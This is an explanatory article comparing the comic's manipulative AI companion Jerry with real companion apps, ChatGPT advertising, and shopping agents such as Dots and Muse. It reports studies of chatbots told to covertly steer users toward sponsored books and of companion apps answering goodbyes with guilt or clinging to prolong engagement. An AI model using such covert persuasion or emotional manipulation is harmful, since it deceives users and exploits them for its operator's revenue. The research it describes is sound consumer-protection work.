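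A few reviewers did look ahead. Hall placed the comic among futures that will arrive shortly "Unless Steps Are Taken". Jacobs, reviewing the finale, could easily imagine Leo and Jerry in a world of virtual assistants and smart homes, and took the story as a warning against embracing such technology wholeheartedly. Nolan Smith made the boldest prediction in *Friendo #1 Review*, writing that the premise could go from science fiction to fact "in a matter of months". Smith's timeframe was specific, but it was much too short for a companion like Jerry.

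## How Jerry compares with real AI companions and shopping assistants

By late 2026, companies offered most of Jerry's features in separate products. Companion apps such as Replika provided friendship, ChatGPT showed advertisements related to the conversation, and two new assistants, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, could shop for users. Unlike Jerry, none of them made its companionship depend on the user's shopping.

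Paknadel had worked in targeted advertising, and the same industry shaped some of the later products, so a common source could explain much of the similarity. The similarities therefore don't show that the comic predicted or influenced anything.

| Product | What the maker earns from | Does it act as a friend? | Can it buy things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerry | Leo's purchases | Yes | Leo seems to do the buying |
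| Companion apps | Subscriptions, in-app purchases and, in some apps, advertising | Yes | They are built for conversation |
| ChatGPT's free and cheapest versions | Advertising, and a fee for the cheapest plan | It is a general assistant | The ads leave the purchase to the user |
| Dots | Subscriptions | It is an assistant | Yes |
| Muse | A planned fee on sales | It is an assistant | Yes |

### What the makers earn from

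Meta's plan for Muse is the closest match to the Manufacturer's business. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes a program that books, buys and negotiates for the user. On October 21, 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company planned to charge businesses a fee when Muse helped them make a sale, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

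Under such a plan, Meta would earn nothing when Muse advised someone to keep an old television. It would also earn more from a shop that paid the fee than from a cheaper one that didn't. Meta has promised to keep Muse conversations away from advertising, but a fee on a completed sale is not an advertisement, so the promise may not remove these incentives. The fee was still only a plan, though, and an incentive doesn't show how Muse behaves.

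OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Its central rule is that they "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". BestMediaInfo's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT ads with guardrails* adds that the company promised to label advertisements as sponsored and separate them from the answer. Only adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan would see them. Free users could avoid them by accepting fewer messages a day or paying for a plan without them. Leo has no such choice, because the Manufacturer doesn't seem to offer a version of Jerry without sales pitches.

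In a May update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced plans to extend the test to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

Even so, advertising brought in little per person. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualized advertising revenue at $1 billion at the end of August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is at most about a dollar a year per user, while a subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240. The average includes subscribers who see no advertisements, so users who see them bring in more. But OpenAI had much more to lose than the Manufacturer if selling drove its users away.

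ChatGPT's ad selection resembles Jerry's use of purchase intent. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns, and the system then runs an auction among advertisers. During the test, the system also used past chats and the user's responses to earlier ads. Unlike Jerry, ChatGPT still answers users who show no interest in buying.

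### Whether a chatbot can steer a purchase

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested how well a chatbot could push shoppers toward particular products. In two experiments in January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495. The participants believed they would receive the book they chose. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

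Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone whether the system had favored any books and, if so, which ones. The last column below shows, on average, what share of the books a participant named were sponsored. Participants who noticed nothing count as zero.

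| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

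Conversation alone made little difference, since the neutral chatbot did not do significantly better than the search page. The large increase came when the researchers told the model to persuade. The models praised the sponsored books, but the tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them briefly and flatly. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused the choices.

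These results suggest that OpenAI's rule about answers matters more than its labels. An advertisement below an independent answer is closest to the experiment's neutral chatbot, so the 61% figure is not a forecast for ChatGPT as long as OpenAI keeps the rule. If OpenAI dropped the rule but kept the labels, users would probably have little protection, because the warning and labels in the experiment did not reduce persuasion by a statistically significant amount. Outsiders would also have trouble detecting the change. Salvi and colleagues note that such systems are difficult to audit without access to their objectives and logs.

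The experiment provides weaker evidence about Leo's main problem, which is that he buys too much. After choosing a book, each participant could exchange it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences among groups were not significant. The chatbots changed which book people chose but didn't make them noticeably more eager to own one. That would be enough for a publisher trying to win sales from other publishers, but Jerry also gets Leo to spend money he doesn't have.

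The participants also spent none of their own money. Books are cheap, and a bad choice does little harm. The typical session lasted about 11 minutes, and repeated conversations could make people more trusting or more suspicious. But the experiment may underestimate what a real seller could do, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, whereas a seller would promote books that suited the reader.

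### Friendship and the goodbye

Companion apps are most like Jerry in how they act as friends. Replika's maker promotes it as "The AI companion who cares". According to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues, such apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. They therefore benefit when users stay longer.

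The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 23% of real conversations with Cleverbot, an old general chatbot, and 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, so the most involved users are the most likely to give an app this opening.

The researchers then tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to play the user and exchange four pairs of messages with the companion. Then they sent a goodbye from a prepared list and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each app, and two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. Some manipulative replies tried to make the user feel guilty, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some described physically holding the user back.

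| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The abstract calls the 1,200 goodbyes "real farewells", although no human user was saying goodbye.

The audit shows that the replies were common but does not show that the companies planned them. The researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, so some of the clinging may have been part of a character's role. That explanation fits Replika less well, because it offers a single companion. Flourish shows that a companion can let a user leave without clinging. It is run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and sold no premium extras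 at the time.

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. After the polite farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. After the most effective manipulative reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper's claim of "up to 14×" more engagement appears to be based on this increase in messages, although people stayed only 82 seconds longer.

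Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after the more forceful replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Three quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were being polite. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, "one more thing" worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

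Jerry pressures Leo by leaving instead of clinging, and the experiment only weakly supports the idea that fear of losing a companion controls people. Guilt had no detectable effect, and the line "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" kept people for the shortest time of the five. But the participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Leo has lost his friends and his partner, so Jerry's absence would hurt him much more.

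OpenAI has a policy that would separate friendship from selling. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, from the Network Advertising Initiative, an American trade group, quotes the policy, which is against placing advertisements in "emotionally reliant contexts" or in conversations about mental and personal health. OpenAI also does not show advertisements to users it believes are under 18.

Jerry depends on the combination that this policy forbids. But the policy applies to certain kinds of conversation, and loneliness doesn't always show in what a person asks. If Leo asked ChatGPT for directions to a shop, the request wouldn't show that he had nobody else to talk to.

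### Buying on the user's behalf

Dots, the personal agents OpenAI launched within ChatGPT in September 2026, go further than Jerry in one respect, because they can make purchases themselves. Depending on which accounts the user has connected, a Dot can browse the web, send emails and buy things without waiting for a request. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to the $20 one on December 2.

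OpenAI's shopping examples are mostly about saving money. In one from *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. The Manufacturer would have no reason to build that feature, since it earns money from sales and a refund reduces them. OpenAI chose these examples to attract customers, so they are weak evidence of what Dots do in practice.

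Like Jerry, Dots learn about the user and offer help before anyone asks. OpenAI also draws them as colorful, fuzzy characters. But it presents them as assistants that look after bills, schedules and websites, whereas Leo values Jerry mainly for his companionship.

*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a payment system that OpenAI introduced for Dots on November 13, at first only for American subscribers to the $100 plan. The user adds a bank card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, total and card, then approves the payment with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real one.

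OpenAI was taking no share of these purchases "for now", according to a CNBC report that Constantin cited. This is an important difference from Jerry and from Meta's plan for Muse, but OpenAI could easily start taking a share.

The approval check would stop a Dot from buying something its user had not agreed to, but it would do little for Leo, who agrees to his purchases. OpenAI expects people eventually to hand over their shopping entirely, within limits on spending, categories of goods or periods of time. A spending limit might help someone like Leo more than a fingerprint scan because he could set it when Jerry wasn't trying to sell him anything, though he could presumably also raise it during a sales pitch.

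### Who answers for harm

American law gives the makers of companion apps and shopping agents no general immunity like that of the Bernays Act. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, creates duties specifically for companions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers AI systems that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations.

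As signed, the law requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referring users to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind that user at least every three hours to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

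A Friendo would probably fall under this law. The duty about suicide would matter most to Leo, who is suicidal by the fourth issue, and he might have a claim if the Manufacturer had no procedure for handling suicidal users. But the duties do not cover selling. The Manufacturer could tell Leo that Jerry is software, which he already knows, refer him to a crisis line, and still withdraw Jerry whenever Leo stopped shopping. To challenge that, Leo would have to rely on more general laws, such as those against unfair business practices.

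Payment rules give shoppers some further protection. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that users keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item. The system also records each approval. That record would help a user whose agent bought the wrong thing, but weaken the case of someone who approved a purchase under pressure and later regretted it.

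People may also fail to blame a company for the pressure that works best. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,137 adults read a goodbye exchange from an imaginary companion app and rated, on a 100-point scale, how much its maker deserved to be sued. The average was 37 when the companion grabbed the user by the arm, but only 17 when it said "one more thing", the reply that had held people longest. A neutral farewell also averaged 17. Keeping someone for an extra minute is a small harm, and the raters were judging a single message. Still, the result suggests lawsuits would be a weak check on a companion whose users don't notice the pressure or don't mind it.
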